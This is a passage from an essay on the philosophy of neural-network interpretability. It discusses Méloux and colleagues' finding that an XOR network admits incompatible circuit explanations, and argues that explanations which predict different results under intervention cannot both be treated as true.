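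Pluralism helps less with the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying the network, so that differences in purpose or level of detail couldn't account for the different explanations. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A pluralist could still accept both as useful, but would need another reason to say that both are true.

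Méloux and colleagues consider the practical view that it may not matter if two explanations of a network differ, as long as both let people predict and control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

This comparison fits only if the two explanations predict the same result for every intervention. Describing the bulldozer by its track speeds or by its forward speed and turn gives the same predictions for every possible change to the tracks, so no experiment can decide between the two descriptions. But a circuit that contains only *A* and one that contains only *B* give different predictions once someone sets *A* to 0.
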